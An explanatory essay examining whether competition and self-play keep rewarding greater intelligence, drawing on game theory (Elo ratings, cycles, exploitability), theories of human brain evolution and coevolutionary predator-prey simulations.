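# Does competition between agents keep rewarding greater intelligence?

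## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Self-play is a method of training a computer program to win a contest by having it play against current or past copies of itself and learn from the results. In June 2017 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the AI laboratory OpenAI, wrote in a research update to Elon Musk that the "solution" to self-play is to become "more and more intelligent, without bound". OpenAI (2024) published the update during its legal dispute with Musk. Sutskever reasoned that agents who share an environment always set one another the right level of difficulty, because the only way to win is to outsmart the rest. On this reasoning, children find other children challenging, and superintelligences would find one another challenging too. He also thought self-play needed little input for what it produced, because the rules of a game can be very simple while the best way to play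 it is immensely complex.

He also planned to act on this opinion. A month later he wrote to Musk that, once computers were fast enough, two to four years of experiments in "a competitive multiagent simulation" would be enough to find the algorithm for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). The hope has lasted longer than that timetable, and *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) again presents agents that compete and cooperate as a natural source of new tasks and solutions.

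*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) explains the reasoning with an example based on Go. Someone plays alone on the usual 19 by 19 grid, using only black stones and trying to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and once the player has found it there is nothing left to learn. If a second player puts down a white stone after each black one, the white stones block the black territory and that solution stops working. The result is a game that has occupied people for millennia.

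Leibo and colleagues call the process an autocurriculum, a sequence of challenges that arises because the agents keep adapting to one another. When one player changes strategy, the other player's best response (the strategy that does best against a given opponent or mixture of opponents) changes too. Once the other player has learned that response, the first has a new problem. Engineers therefore don't have to build each new environment by hand. Leibo and colleagues suspect that living things also got new challenges this way, through coevolution, the evolution of populations, or of members of one population, whose success depends on each other. One theory of human intelligence, in which our ancestors grew clever by having to outwit their companions, describes an autocurriculum of this kind. But they wrote only that challenges "may" grow more complex "under certain conditions", which is a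 considerably weaker claim than Sutskever's.

### Three claims in one

Sutskever's sentence combines three claims, each of which can be true without the others. The first is that the returns to intelligence (how much more an agent gains in a given setting from a further increase in its ability) never fall to zero. The second is that new challenges keep arising. The third is that the ability gained is general, so an agent that has learned to outsmart its rivals can also do other things.

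Suppose two clerks race to add columns of figures. However fast they both are, the faster one wins, so the race keeps rewarding greater ability. But the task is the same every day, and skill at adding helps with little else.

Another example is chess with an extra rule that lets either player declare a draw at any moment. This game has as many ideas left to discover as ordinary chess, but no amount of skill can beat an opponent who declares a draw on move one. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo et al., 2019) makes the same point about games in general. If players can force a tie, safe play is trivial, but there are still rich strategies and counter-strategies worth finding.

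Learning to read is the opposite case. Reading is useful for nearly everything, but the task hardly changes, and once a child is fluent, more practice helps less and less.

The same distinction applies to real systems. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) class the Go program AlphaGo as both open-ended and narrow, because self-play at Go cannot by itself lead to science that combines insights from distant fields. A process is open-ended in their sense if it keeps producing behaviour that is new and still learnable, with no fixed end point. Their formal definition uses an observer who tries to predict what the process will produce next. The process is novel if, whenever the observer stops learning, it always goes on to produce something harder to predict. It is learnable if seeing more of the past always improves the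 prediction. Static on a television screen is not novel, because once the observer has learned the distribution of the noise, there is nothing more to learn. A television that someone keeps switching to arbitrary channels is not learnable, because the earlier channels don't help predict the next.

Hughes and colleagues also allow for processes that are open-ended only up to some time horizon. Experiments can test only this version, because a finite experiment can show that new behaviour was still appearing when it ended, but not that it would keep appearing indefinitely.

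### Ratings, and why self-play cannot grade itself

Most of the contests that researchers study are zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. The usual measure of strength in them is the Elo rating, a number for each player such that the difference between two ratings predicts the expected score. If a player is rated *d* points above the opponent, the expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

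E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)).

For *d* = 100, the exponent is −0.25 and 10 to that power is about 0.56, so E is 1/1.56, or about 64%. A lead of 200 points gives 76%, and 400 gives 91%.

The curve flattens towards the top. The first 100 points of advantage raise the expected score by 14 percentage points, but going from a lead of 800 to 900 raises it only from 99.0% to 99.4%. Balduzzi and colleagues explain why this is a serious problem for a learning program. The program learns by making small changes and following those that raise its score, and against a far weaker opponent hardly any change makes a visible difference. Self-play keeps the gap near zero, where the curve is steepest. This is the mathematical point behind Sutskever's remark about the exact level of challenge, and it is correct within its limits.

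In a symmetric zero-sum game (one in which both sides have the same options, or take turns at going first), the payoff to player *v* against player *w* is the negative of the payoff to *w* against *v*. If the same player is on both sides, the payoff must equal its own negative, so it is zero. A beginner and a world champion each score 50% against a copy of themselves. Reward in self-play can therefore stay flat whether the player improves enormously or not at all.

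Comparing each version with the one before does not solve this problem. Suppose three strategies form a ring, each beating the next 64% of the time, and a program always switches to the strategy that beats its current one. If each new version were rated only against its predecessor, the program would gain 100 points per switch. After 30 switches it would have gained 3,000 points, even though it would be using the same strategy it started with.

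A fixed opponent misleads in a different way, because an agent can score well against it while getting worse at other tasks. In *Search Self-play* (2025), one language model, the proposer, set questions that another, the solver, had to answer by searching. When the experimenters froze the proposer and trained only the solver, the solver's reward climbed quickly to nearly 0.9, but its scores on two outside sets of questions rose for a while and then fell. So whether or not the opponent changes, progress needs to be measured against something outside the training: human players, a varied set of opponents that took no part in the training, or tasks the agent has never met. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which language models trained by self-play collapse by default if the designers fail either to filter the training data or to tie the reward to something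 real.

### Cycles and ceilings

The ring of three strategies is a less extreme version of rock-paper-scissors, the standard example of a non-transitive game. A game is transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. Results between chess players are roughly transitive. An Elo table has to give rock, paper and scissors equal ratings, so it predicts a 50% score between rock and paper, even though paper always wins.

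Balduzzi and colleagues write that self-play "assumes transitivity", meaning that a version which beats the previous one also beats all the earlier ones. This assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors. If a learner starts with rock and always switches to the best response to its current move, it plays paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each version completely beats the one before it, but after three steps the learner is back where it started.

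Rock-paper-scissors also has a ceiling. A player who picks each option at random, a third of the time, breaks even on average against everybody. Two players who both do this are at a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every zero-sum game with two players and finitely many strategies has at least one. If the game is symmetric, an equilibrium strategy beats or ties every opponent on average. Further intelligence gives no advantage against a player who uses such a strategy, because the best average result available is a tie.

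Exploitability measures the distance from this ceiling. It is how much a best-responding opponent can win from a strategy, above the value of the game (the average result when both sides play perfectly, which is zero in a symmetric game). For example, suppose someone plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter each, with a win counting as 1 and a loss as −1. The opponent's best response is to always play paper, which wins half of the games, loses a quarter and ties the rest, so the exploitability is 0.25 per game. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, and playing all three equally often at random has an exploitability of 0.

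A program can be strong in ordinary play and still be highly exploitable. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI's program for the video game Dota had beaten its best human tester, but that people could still exploit it "by playing weirdly".

The ceiling matters most in games with few strategies, where Leibo and colleagues expect an autocurriculum to approach the equilibrium and stop there. Go and chess are also finite, but they are so large that self-play in them "really does seem" to keep finding new ideas, as Leibo and colleagues write with programs such as AlphaZero in mind. The ceiling also limits only the result that a player can guarantee. A player who departs from equilibrium to exploit a particular opponent's mistakes can win more than a perfectly safe player would, so greater ability may continue to improve results as long as opponents remain fallible.

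The cycles are on the same scale. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proved that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, in which each beats the next and the last beats the first. In the proof, two players use their opening moves to identify themselves to each other while either can still win, then steer the game to the result the cycle requires. Even noughts and crosses allows 47 strategies with any chosen pattern of wins and losses among them.

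Strategies that deliberately lose games are poor ones. Czarnecki and colleagues therefore propose that games people enjoy have the shape of a spinning top, with skill as the vertical axis and the number of cycles as the width. There are few cycles among the worst strategies, a vast number in the middle, and progressively fewer as skill approaches the equilibrium. They found this shape in all nine games they examined.

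### What the doubters expect

Leibo and colleagues themselves raise the objection that competition can go in cycles. They write that an autocurriculum in a game like rock-paper-scissors "endlessly chases its own tail". The details may differ each time round, but the challenges repeat. Forgetting can produce the same result in an otherwise transitive game, because once a program forgets how to beat its predecessors, their strategies can work again.

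The usual remedy is population training, which means training against a varied pool of opponents instead of only the latest one. It works because none of rock, paper and scissors can beat every member of a pool that contains all three, so anything that does must be better in some more lasting way. Czarnecki and colleagues proved a version of this for games made of layers of skill, with cycles only inside a layer. Progress is guaranteed if the pool is at least as large as the lowest layer its members occupy. In the middle of the spinning top, where the layers are largest, a pool of that size may be impossible.

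Balduzzi and colleagues tested the remedy on two games with many cycles. One was Colonel Blotto, where each player secretly divides ten coins among three areas and whoever puts more coins in an area wins it. Plain self-play did worst in both games. But when they kept every version self-play had produced and evaluated them together, the collection did slightly better at Blotto than two of the three population methods. At least in Blotto, much of self-play's poor performance seems to have come from discarding old versions.

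Another worry is that learners run out of new experience. In *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) observe that a learner in a small, unchanging world settles into repeating the same actions in the same situations, so it generates no new data and its learning stagnates. Rivals disrupt this routine only temporarily, because groups of learning agents also tend to converge on a fixed point or a cycle. They consider arms races between two players especially limited. Citing the spinning-top account of games, they argue that as skill rises, the possible strategies narrow to a small set that beat one another in a cycle. They think innovation can keep building on itself only outside two-player zero-sum games, where alliances, imitation and culture play a part.

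That inference is weaker than it looks, because the spinning top describes all the strategies a game contains. The narrowing affects a learner only if it gets near the tip, which may be very far up for a game like Go. The thinning of the cycles also reduces the concern about going in circles, since near the top "stronger" comes to mean the same thing against every opponent. The two objections therefore conflict to some extent, because a game may avoid one in a way that exposes it to the other.

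Neither of them covers generality. Players in a contest could keep improving for centuries and still gain only specialisation, meaning ability that works against the opponents or tasks met in training and fails outside them. *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (2026) argues that harder and harder episodes do not make a curriculum open-ended unless the learner also discovers skills that it can recombine elsewhere. It also argues that self-play without some pressure to reuse skills risks accumulating brittle tricks.

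This question is part of a broader disagreement about training environments, competitive or not. The "easy paths" hypothesis holds that many environments lead a learner by gradual improvement to general intelligence, because general intelligence does far better in them than narrow skill. The "hard paths" hypothesis holds that such environments are rare, even among complicated ones, and that most learners get stuck with a narrow skill that works well enough. The record of game-playing programs favours hard paths. Programs that could do little else mastered chess and then Go, though many people had expected each game to require general intelligence. Human intelligence is weaker evidence for easy paths than it seems, because any creature able to ask the question must come from an environment that produced general intelligence, however unusual that environment was.

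Researchers had not used up the existing environments when they began to ask for richer ones. Many games were still unsolved, and nobody had failed at Go because they lacked a correct simulation of the board. This supports the reply that environments have never been the bottleneck, but it leaves open whether better environments would have taken the same methods further. Language models have since strengthened the case for easy paths in one respect, because training on human text produced broad ability. But people wrote that text, so its success as training material does not show that competition between programs would have produced the same ability.

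The answer may well differ from one contest to another, and four questions bring out where.

1. Did the rivals stay matched? If one side pulls far ahead, both end up on the flat parts of the Elo curve, where neither has much to learn from the other.
2. How long did greater ability keep paying? The end of this stretch is saturation, the point after which further ability brings little or no further reward, and only an outside yardstick can locate it reliably.
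3. What stopped it? The rules may impose a ceiling, the players may have begun to go in circles or to forget, or ability may have come to cost more than it earned, as it can for an animal that has to feed its brain. An experiment that ended because the money ran out has not found a limit of any of these kinds.
4. Did the ability carry over to anything else? This is the question of transfer, the gain on a different task that comes from training on this one, and victories over the original rivals cannot answer it.

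## Human brain evolution as an arms race

The human brain is the natural precedent people cite most often for the claim that competition keeps rewarding greater intelligence. Over about four million years, brains in the human line tripled in size, and they now weigh about 1.3 kg in an average woman. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy at rest, so most explanations look for a benefit that outweighed this energy use. One explanation is that our ancestors needed better brains because their companions had better brains too.

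### The social intelligence hypothesis

The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey gave this explanation its modern form in his 1976 essay *The social function of intellect*. Apes do well on laboratory puzzles, but finding food in the wild seemed to him to require much less intelligence than they had. He concluded that the hard problems in an ape's life came from other apes, who want the same food and mates and respond to whatever it does. Each generation that gets better at handling its companions raises the standard for the next. Humphrey expected this escalation to end eventually, most likely when social disputes took more time to settle than the animals could spare.

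Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten later developed the idea as "Machiavellian intelligence", in which the typical skill is deception. The best-known evidence came from the anthropologist Robin Dunbar. In 1992 he compared 38 primate genera and found that those with a larger neocortex (the folded outer part of the brain) relative to the rest of the brain lived in larger groups. If humans fit the same pattern, they would live in groups of about 150.

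A correlation between brain size and group size doesn't show that competition within the group was responsible, and Dunbar himself doubts the purely competitive explanation. In *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, Dunbar and Shultz (2017) ask why an animal would live in a close-knit group if the main result was that the others exploited it. A loose herd would offer just as many chances to exploit others. Dunbar and Shultz count at least five social hypotheses, several of which center on learning or on keeping a group together.

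Mark Flinn, David Geary and Carol Ward argued for competition more directly in 2005, to explain why the process went so much further in humans than in other apes. In their account, our ancestors became ecologically dominant, meaning they mastered predators and food supplies well enough that other people became the main threat to their survival and reproduction. Coalitions then competed with each other, and whenever one got better at planning or building alliances, the others came under pressure. This version of the hypothesis is the closest to Sutskever's, because other minds make up most of the environment that matters.

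### A model of the runaway

Gavrilets and Vose (2006) simulated such a race in *The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence* to see whether it would start and how far it would go. Their populations had 50 to 150 members, about the size of an early human group. Each individual inherited a learning ability, which determined how quickly it picked up strategies from others, and a cerebral capacity, which determined how many strategies it could hold. Individuals did not inherit the strategies themselves, which males occasionally invented, learned from others and forgot. More valuable strategies tended to be more complex, and complex ones took longer to learn.

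Males then competed in pairs for mates. A male's strength was the sum of the values of the strategies he knew, and his chance of beating a rival depended on *D*, the difference between their two sums:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−0.5D)).

This is the Elo curve on another scale. Strategies that both males know cancel out, so only an advantage over the rival counts. An average strategy is worth about 0.5, so a male who knows two more than his rival has a *D* of 1 and wins 62% of the time. With the default settings, a male who wins 62% of his contests is about twice as likely to father each child as a male who wins half.

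The cost of cleverness is a lower chance of surviving to adulthood. If *a* is learning ability on a scale from 0 to 1, and *k* is capacity as a fraction of the maximum allowed, the chance of survival is

v = e^(−(a² + k²)/8).

At the maximum of both traits this is 78%, compared with 100% for an individual with neither. A small lead over rivals therefore far outweighs the disadvantage of the brain, but only until the rivals catch up. After that, everyone has the same disadvantage without a lead to make up for it.

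For thousands of generations very little happened in the simulations, because each trait does only harm without the other. Eventually mutations supplied both traits at a time when there was something to learn, and both rose rapidly in what Gavrilets and Vose call the cognitive explosion. It typically began after 5,000 to 25,000 generations and produced substantial abilities within another 5,000 to 10,000. Both traits then stopped growing. In one setting learning ability averaged 0.33 and capacity 54.5 out of a possible 64, which by the formula above would kill about a tenth of the young. When Gavrilets and Vose reduced the number of mates available to an unbeaten male from 20 to 5, average capacity fell from 57.0 to 47.5.

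Learning ability stopped increasing at the point where the penalty for a further increase would have equalled the benefit, but capacity generally kept growing until it approached the maximum that the modellers had set. The penalty for capacity depended on the fraction of that maximum in use, so raising the maximum reduced the penalty for each extra strategy. The model therefore gives a reason to expect a limit but can't predict how large a brain would be at that limit.

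The strategies also became simpler during the explosion, even as males came to know more of them. Complex strategies helped the males who knew them, but simple ones spread faster from one male to the next and replaced the complex ones. This counts against the expectation that competition will keep generating harder problems.

Gavrilets and Vose tested whether the Machiavellian explanation is plausible, and they warned against applying their model directly to human history. One of its assumptions, that competition between males for mates favors larger brains, also fits living primates badly. In *Sexual Selection and the Evolution of Brain Size in Primates*, Schillaci (2006) found that relative brain size is smaller in species where males compete more for mates, and largest in monogamous species. Human ancestors may have been an exception, but competition between males doesn't seem to enlarge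 brains in general.

### Comparisons between species

In 2017 Alex DeCasien, Scott Williams and James Higham also challenged the correlation between brain size and group size. They compared more than 140 primate species, several times as many as most earlier studies. After they allowed for body size and how closely the species were related, diet predicted brain size, but group size and their other measures of social life did not. Fruit eaters had about 25% more brain tissue than leaf eaters of the same weight. Fruit is harder to find than leaves but supplies more energy, so it could have made large brains either more useful or easier to fuel.

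Later comparisons mostly allow for both diet and social life as causes of larger brains. Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021) found that diet was the most consistent predictor of brain size in primates, with some support for social life (*Why big brains?*). Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), using the largest primate sample then available, found that both had an effect (*Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*). The evidence from birds is less favourable to the social hypothesis. In 1,886 species, Hardie and Cooney (2022) found strong effects of how the birds forage and how their young develop (*Sociality, ecology and developmental constraints predict variation in brain size across birds*). Social bonds and territory also had effects, but in the opposite direction to what the social hypothesis predicts.

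Defenders of the hypothesis reply that the result depends on how brain size is measured. In *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, Shultz and Dunbar (2022) reviewed 44 studies and concluded that social life correlates with neocortex size and absolute brain size, whereas diet correlates with brain size relative to the body. If most social reasoning takes place in the neocortex, a test on the whole brain could miss the effect.

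Some independent evidence supports this reply. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* (2024) used the distance a species travels each day as a measure of how hard food is to find, and population density as a measure of how demanding its social life is. Travel distance had a clear effect on the whole brain and on both regions studied. Population density had about as much effect as travel distance on the frontal pole, at the very front of the brain, but much less on the whole brain and no statistically significant effect on the other region.

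None of these comparisons can establish why human brains grew. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025) point out in *Why did the human brain size evolve?* that animals whose brains grew for some other reason may then have become able to live in larger groups. Similarly, larger brains could have come first and made difficult diets possible. Whatever enlarged brains in monkeys may also have had little to do with brain growth in the line of apes that led to humans.

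### Food, partners and rivals

In *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, González-Forero and Gardner (2018) tried to get around these problems with a model that predicts brain size in kilograms. At each age, a simulated woman divides a limited amount of energy between her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Her brain stores skills, which take energy to learn and remember, and she uses them to obtain more energy. The figures for how much energy her tissues use come mostly from measurements of real people. The model then finds the pattern of growth that natural selection would favour.

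In González-Forero and Gardner's model, a woman can forage alone, pool her skills with a partner of the same age, compete with one such peer for energy, or join a partner against another pair. The researchers tried every mixture of these four challenges that their method could solve. The mixture that best matched real adults was 60% foraging alone, 30% cooperation, 10% competition between groups and almost no competition between individuals. It produced a brain of 1.28 kg, compared with an observed average of 1.31 kg.

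More cooperation made brains smaller, because a woman could rely on her partner's skills instead of developing her own. More competition between individuals made brains larger only if additional skill kept bringing fairly large benefits, and the resulting bodies were smaller than human ones. When groups competed often and also cooperated a great deal, arms races in brain size began, but brain size then rose and fell in cycles or collapsed instead of staying large. This happened because food became so hard to win from clever rivals that individuals did better if they stopped growing and reproduced early.

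In *Sizing up human brain evolution*, McElreath (2018) explains why rivals and nature have such different effects. Roots don't become harder to dig up when a woman gets better at digging, but if she gets better at outwitting her neighbours, selection improves the neighbours too, and her gain disappears. Biologists call this a Red Queen process, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Leigh Van Valen coined the name in 1973 to explain why old groups of species seemed just as likely to die out as young ones. His explanation was that however well a species adapts, its competitors, predators and parasites keep adapting too.

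Sutskever argues that evenly matched rivals are an advantage because they keep the challenge at the right level. In González-Forero and Gardner's model, such rivals are a reason to stop putting resources into intelligence, because the simulated woman has to feed her brain out of what she wins. Harder competition leaves all the women with less food, and so with less to support a larger brain. Gavrilets and Vose's males compete for shares of a fixed number of births, so the total stays the same however clever they all become. An arms race can therefore continue much longer if the total prize doesn't shrink and someone else supplies the energy for larger brains.

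The 60% figure needs some caution because nobody measured how early humans divided their time. González-Forero and Gardner searched for the shares that best reproduced adult brain size and adult body size, and they could adjust three shares and choose between two learning curves. The model also includes only competition for energy. It leaves out rivalry over mates and status, the core of the Machiavellian hypothesis, unless that rivalry affects how much a woman eats. McElreath adds that some predictions are sensitive to exactly how skill translates into reproductive success. Even so, the model shows that an arms race between brains doesn't automatically lead to large ones.

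González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, followed the same model through evolutionary time. Natural selection in the model favoured more ovarian follicles close to ovulation, which determine fertility, and never directly favoured larger brains. Under the right conditions, growth patterns that produced more follicles late in development also produced larger brains as a by-product. But this result follows partly from the model's assumptions. González-Forero made survival constant and fertility proportional to the number of follicles, so brain size could affect reproduction only through development.

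The fossils only partly support this model. Its simulations end close to the adult brain and body sizes of six human species, but González-Forero chose the settings to produce that match, so the path the simulations take to those sizes is a better test. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles found that the simulated Neanderthals and their likely ancestors, *Homo heidelbergensis*, reached full brain size much too early to fit the fossils. The brain mass of the simulated *Homo habilis*, an early species, swung between 400 g and almost 1,000 g before it settled.

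In some models, cooperation favours greater intelligence. McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012), in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, simulated small neural networks whose size and structure could evolve. The networks played games in which each player can gain by letting the other do the work. Deciding when to cooperate took intelligence, so selection favoured more capable networks. Those networks were harder to deal with, which favoured still greater ability and led to a Machiavellian arms race. The apparent contradiction with González-Forero and Gardner arises because in their model a partner's skill replaces one's own, whereas here a player needs skill to judge its partner. McNally and colleagues' result also suggests that an arms race may depend on cooperation being worthwhile.

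A third group of theories holds that brains grew because people had more and more to gain by learning from one another. Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018) modelled this process in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, and González-Forero and Gardner's results are compatible with it. Their model produced human-sized brains only when additional skill kept bringing large benefits, and a large store of shared knowledge could have that effect. *Runaway brain-culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* even presents Gavrilets and Vose's model as an example of the cultural theory. Under that theory, any demanding skill that is learned from others and helps reproduction could drive brain growth, whether or not the learner uses it to compete. On this reading, rivalry between the simulated males supplied the reward in Gavrilets and Vose's model, but a different reward could have started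 the same runaway process.

### Why the growth stopped

Growth in human brain size eventually stopped, whatever had caused it. According to Gavrilets and Vose, brain size stabilised or declined slightly over the last 35,000 to 50,000 years, and González-Forero and Gómez-Robles cite estimates that place a decline within the last 10,000. A smaller brain isn't necessarily less capable, but natural selection had evidently stopped favouring larger brains.

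Energy probably limits brain size. A child's brain uses so much of it that the rest of the body may have to grow more slowly, which leaves human children small and vulnerable for longer than young apes. Birth is probably another limit, because the baby's head has to pass through the mother's pelvis. Evolution has partly eased both limits, since much of the brain's growth takes place after birth and the gut, which also uses a lot of energy, has become smaller.

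Neither limit seems to have been absolute. Neanderthal women had brains of about 1.44 kg, roughly a tenth heavier than those of modern women, although their bodies were also heavier. Since a close relative could give birth to and feed children who grew such large brains, it seems more likely that the drawbacks of a larger brain had come to outweigh its benefits than that a larger brain had become physically impossible. The fossils can't show whether the benefits had shrunk or the drawbacks had grown.

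### An arms race that snakes have won in places

Richard Dawkins and John Krebs gave the general account of biological arms races in 1979. They pointed out that the stakes are often unequal. A rabbit that loses a chase dies, while the fox only misses a meal when the rabbit escapes, so selection acts more strongly on the rabbit. In their account, a race may end when one side dies out or when both reach a point where the disadvantages of further improvement outweigh the benefits, or the two sides may go through repeated cycles.

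An arms race can also stop because one side gets too far ahead, as has happened between newts and snakes in parts of western North America. The rough-skinned newt carries tetrodotoxin, the nerve poison found in pufferfish, and the common garter snake has evolved resistance to it. Hanifin, Brodie and Brodie (2008), in *Phenotypic Mismatches Reveal Escape from Arms-Race Coevolution*, measured poison and resistance across the two species' shared range. In more than a third of the places they sampled, the two were so badly matched that neither could exert selection on the other, and in every one of those places the snakes were ahead. Slightly more poison doesn't help a newt if the local snakes can eat even the most poisonous newts, so the race has stopped there, at least for now. Hanifin and colleagues attribute the snakes' lead to genes of large effect, which let them gain much of their resistance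 at once.

Coevolution may not explain the whole pattern. In *The geographic mosaic of arms race coevolution*, Hague, Stokes and colleagues (2020) found that the newts' poison and the snakes' resistance correspond where the two live together. But differences in poison between places correlated more closely with the newts' ancestry than with the snakes' resistance.

Resistance to one poison is a very specialised ability, since it doesn't help a snake catch a frog or escape from a hawk. It is also simple enough that a few mutations can decide the arms race. Intelligence probably depends on many more genes, so one side is less likely to win that suddenly, but the example shows that rivals stay evenly matched only if neither makes an advance that the other can't counter.

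### Yudkowsky's argument from hominids

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked whether an AI that improved itself would soon face diminishing returns. He argued that hominids (humans and their extinct relatives) hadn't faced them, at least for most of their evolution. His argument is about returns to intelligence and would support the first part of Sutskever's claim, though he wasn't writing about competition.

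Yudkowsky's argument begins with the body's energy budget. In a species near evolutionary equilibrium, a little extra energy should help reproduction about as much in the brain as in the immune system. Otherwise, selection would move energy to where it helped more. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If further thinking were worth little, selection should then favour a smaller brain. But hominid brains grew until they were about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky concludes that improvements in how the brain worked made additional brain tissue more valuable. Economists call the equivalent effect, such as people spending more on light when lighting becomes cheaper, the Jevons paradox.

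Yudkowsky also notes that it took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and only 1.8 million from there to *Homo sapiens*, so progress doesn't seem to have slowed. Stronger selection on brains could explain some of the speed, but he thinks the mathematics of mutations limits how much. A mutation that raises reproduction by a fraction *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through a population of *N*, and it takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to do so. For an advantage of 3% in a population of 500,000, the chance is 6% and the time 875 generations. With a hundredth of that advantage, the chance would be 0.06% and the time about 87,500 generations, or some two million years. If each improvement in intelligence had brought so small an advantage, human intelligence would hardly have evolved at all.

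This shows that the improvements brought reproductive success, but not that they let people do much more. Yudkowsky concedes the point for runaway sexual selection, where everyone prefers the partner who seems cleverest, even if only slightly. In Gavrilets and Vose's simulation, for example, two extra tricks doubled males' chances of fatherhood. Competition can keep greatly rewarding a small lead long after the lead has stopped being useful for anything else.

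González-Forero's model challenges an earlier step in the argument, the assumption that selection can freely move energy to the organ where it does the most good. In the model, development prevents this by restricting which combinations of traits can evolve, and brains grow even though selection doesn't reward large brains. If anything like this happened in reality, brain size isn't a reliable measure of how valuable intelligence was. The recent decline in brain size is a problem even on Yudkowsky's own reasoning, and he accepts that the rewards for further cognition may have levelled off. He also discusses the possibility that language, which lets people build on one another's knowledge, was a gain that a species can make only once.

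The hominid record is hard to use as evidence for Sutskever's claim. If our ancestors became more intelligent by outwitting one another, competition was responsible, but the rewards may have depended mostly on being smarter than rivals. If they became more intelligent mainly by finding food, their intelligence was useful in itself, but rivals had little to do with it. Human intelligence certainly transferred to tasks it didn't evolve for, such as linear algebra, but that is transfer from competition only if the first account is right.

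## Evolved predators and prey in simulation

Researchers who evolve computer programs can store every generation and test any two against each other, which nobody can do with modern humans and *Homo erectus*. In the 1990s, several researchers used this to look for arms races. They gave each simulated animal a small neural network to steer it and a genome, usually a list of numbers that set the network's connection strengths. The animals competed, the more successful ones left copies with random mutations, and the copies competed in turn.

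### The first contests

Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, evolved bodies as well as brains in 1994. His creatures were jointed blocks in a world with simulated gravity and friction. Two of them started on opposite sides of a cube, and after eight seconds the one closer to the cube got the higher score. If they ended up at distances d1 and d2, the first creature scored

1 + (d2 − d1)/(d1 + d2).

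A creature that finished 1 unit from the cube while its opponent was 3 units away scored 1.5, and the opponent scored 0.5. The two scores always add up to 2, so the average score stays at 1 however good the creatures become.

Sims usually kept 300 creatures and let the best fifth reproduce. Most runs had two species, and each creature fought the other species' best member from the previous generation. Some crawled or rolled to the cube, and others fell on it with an outstretched arm. Later ones shoved the opponent away or covered the cube with their bodies. Some of these counter-strategies stopped working after the other species made a small adjustment, while others permanently defeated the original strategy and forced the losing species to find a new one. In one of the four runs Sims plotted, one species succeeded early and the other never found a counter-strategy.

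Sims's plots compare each species only with its current rival, so they can't show whether generation 100 would have beaten generation 50. He did play the best creatures from different runs against each other, and the winner batted the cube aside with one arm and caught it with the other. Most of the creatures didn't adjust their behavior to what their opponent did. Sims suspected they would have become more adaptable if they had faced many species instead of one.

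To measure whether simulated pursuers and evaders were improving, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller ran current individuals against opponents from earlier generations in 1995, a test known as CIAO (current individual against ancestral opponents). If both sides have improved, a new pursuer should catch old evaders more easily than new ones. If the populations have gone in circles, the new pursuer will do well against some ancestors and badly against others, depending on the strategies those ancestors used.

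Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano worked with small wheeled robots. In the version in Floreano, Nolfi and Mondada's *Co-Evolution and Ontogenetic Change in Competing Robots*, the predator could see, while the prey had only proximity sensors but moved faster. Efficient chases and escapes appeared within a few generations. In *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*, Nolfi and Floreano (1998) then asked when such a start leads to an arms race. They extended Cliff and Miller's test into a "master tournament", in which individuals from each generation also meet opponents from later generations.

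Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, review this work and conclude that it gave no evidence of lasting general progress. They report that similar strategies usually disappeared and came back repeatedly, both in Cliff and Miller's populations and in Nolfi and Floreano's. These runs lasted only a few hundred generations, so they don't rule out later progress. Still, Nolfi and Floreano found that coevolution adapted better than simple evolution in some cases.

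Simione and Nolfi distinguish three kinds of progress that the early experiments tended to conflate. Local progress means doing better against current opponents, and historical progress means doing better against past ones too. Global progress, which Sutskever's claim requires, means doing better against opponents in general, including any the agent has never met.

### How the races stall

The best-known failure is cycling, as in rock-paper-scissors. If predators evolve to lunge left, prey do better by dodging right. Once predators evolve to lunge right, dodging left works again. According to Simione and Nolfi, each new strategy in such a cycle is genetically close to one the same population used before, so returning to an old strategy is easier than evolving one that handles both cases. Similar cycles occur in nature, for example in the mating strategies of male side-blotched lizards.

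Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, reproduced the problem with players made only of numbers. In their simplest game, each player has one number and the higher number wins. In another, each player has two numbers, which can stand for two separate abilities. The players are compared only on the ability where their numbers are closer, and the higher number wins.

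A player at (5, 5) loses to a mutant at (6, 3). The gap between them is smaller on the first number (1 versus 2), so only that number counts, and 6 is more than 5. The mutant loses to a player at (4, 4), because the gap is now smaller on the second number, and 4 is more than 3. But (5, 5) beats (4, 4), because it is higher on both numbers, so the three players form a ring.

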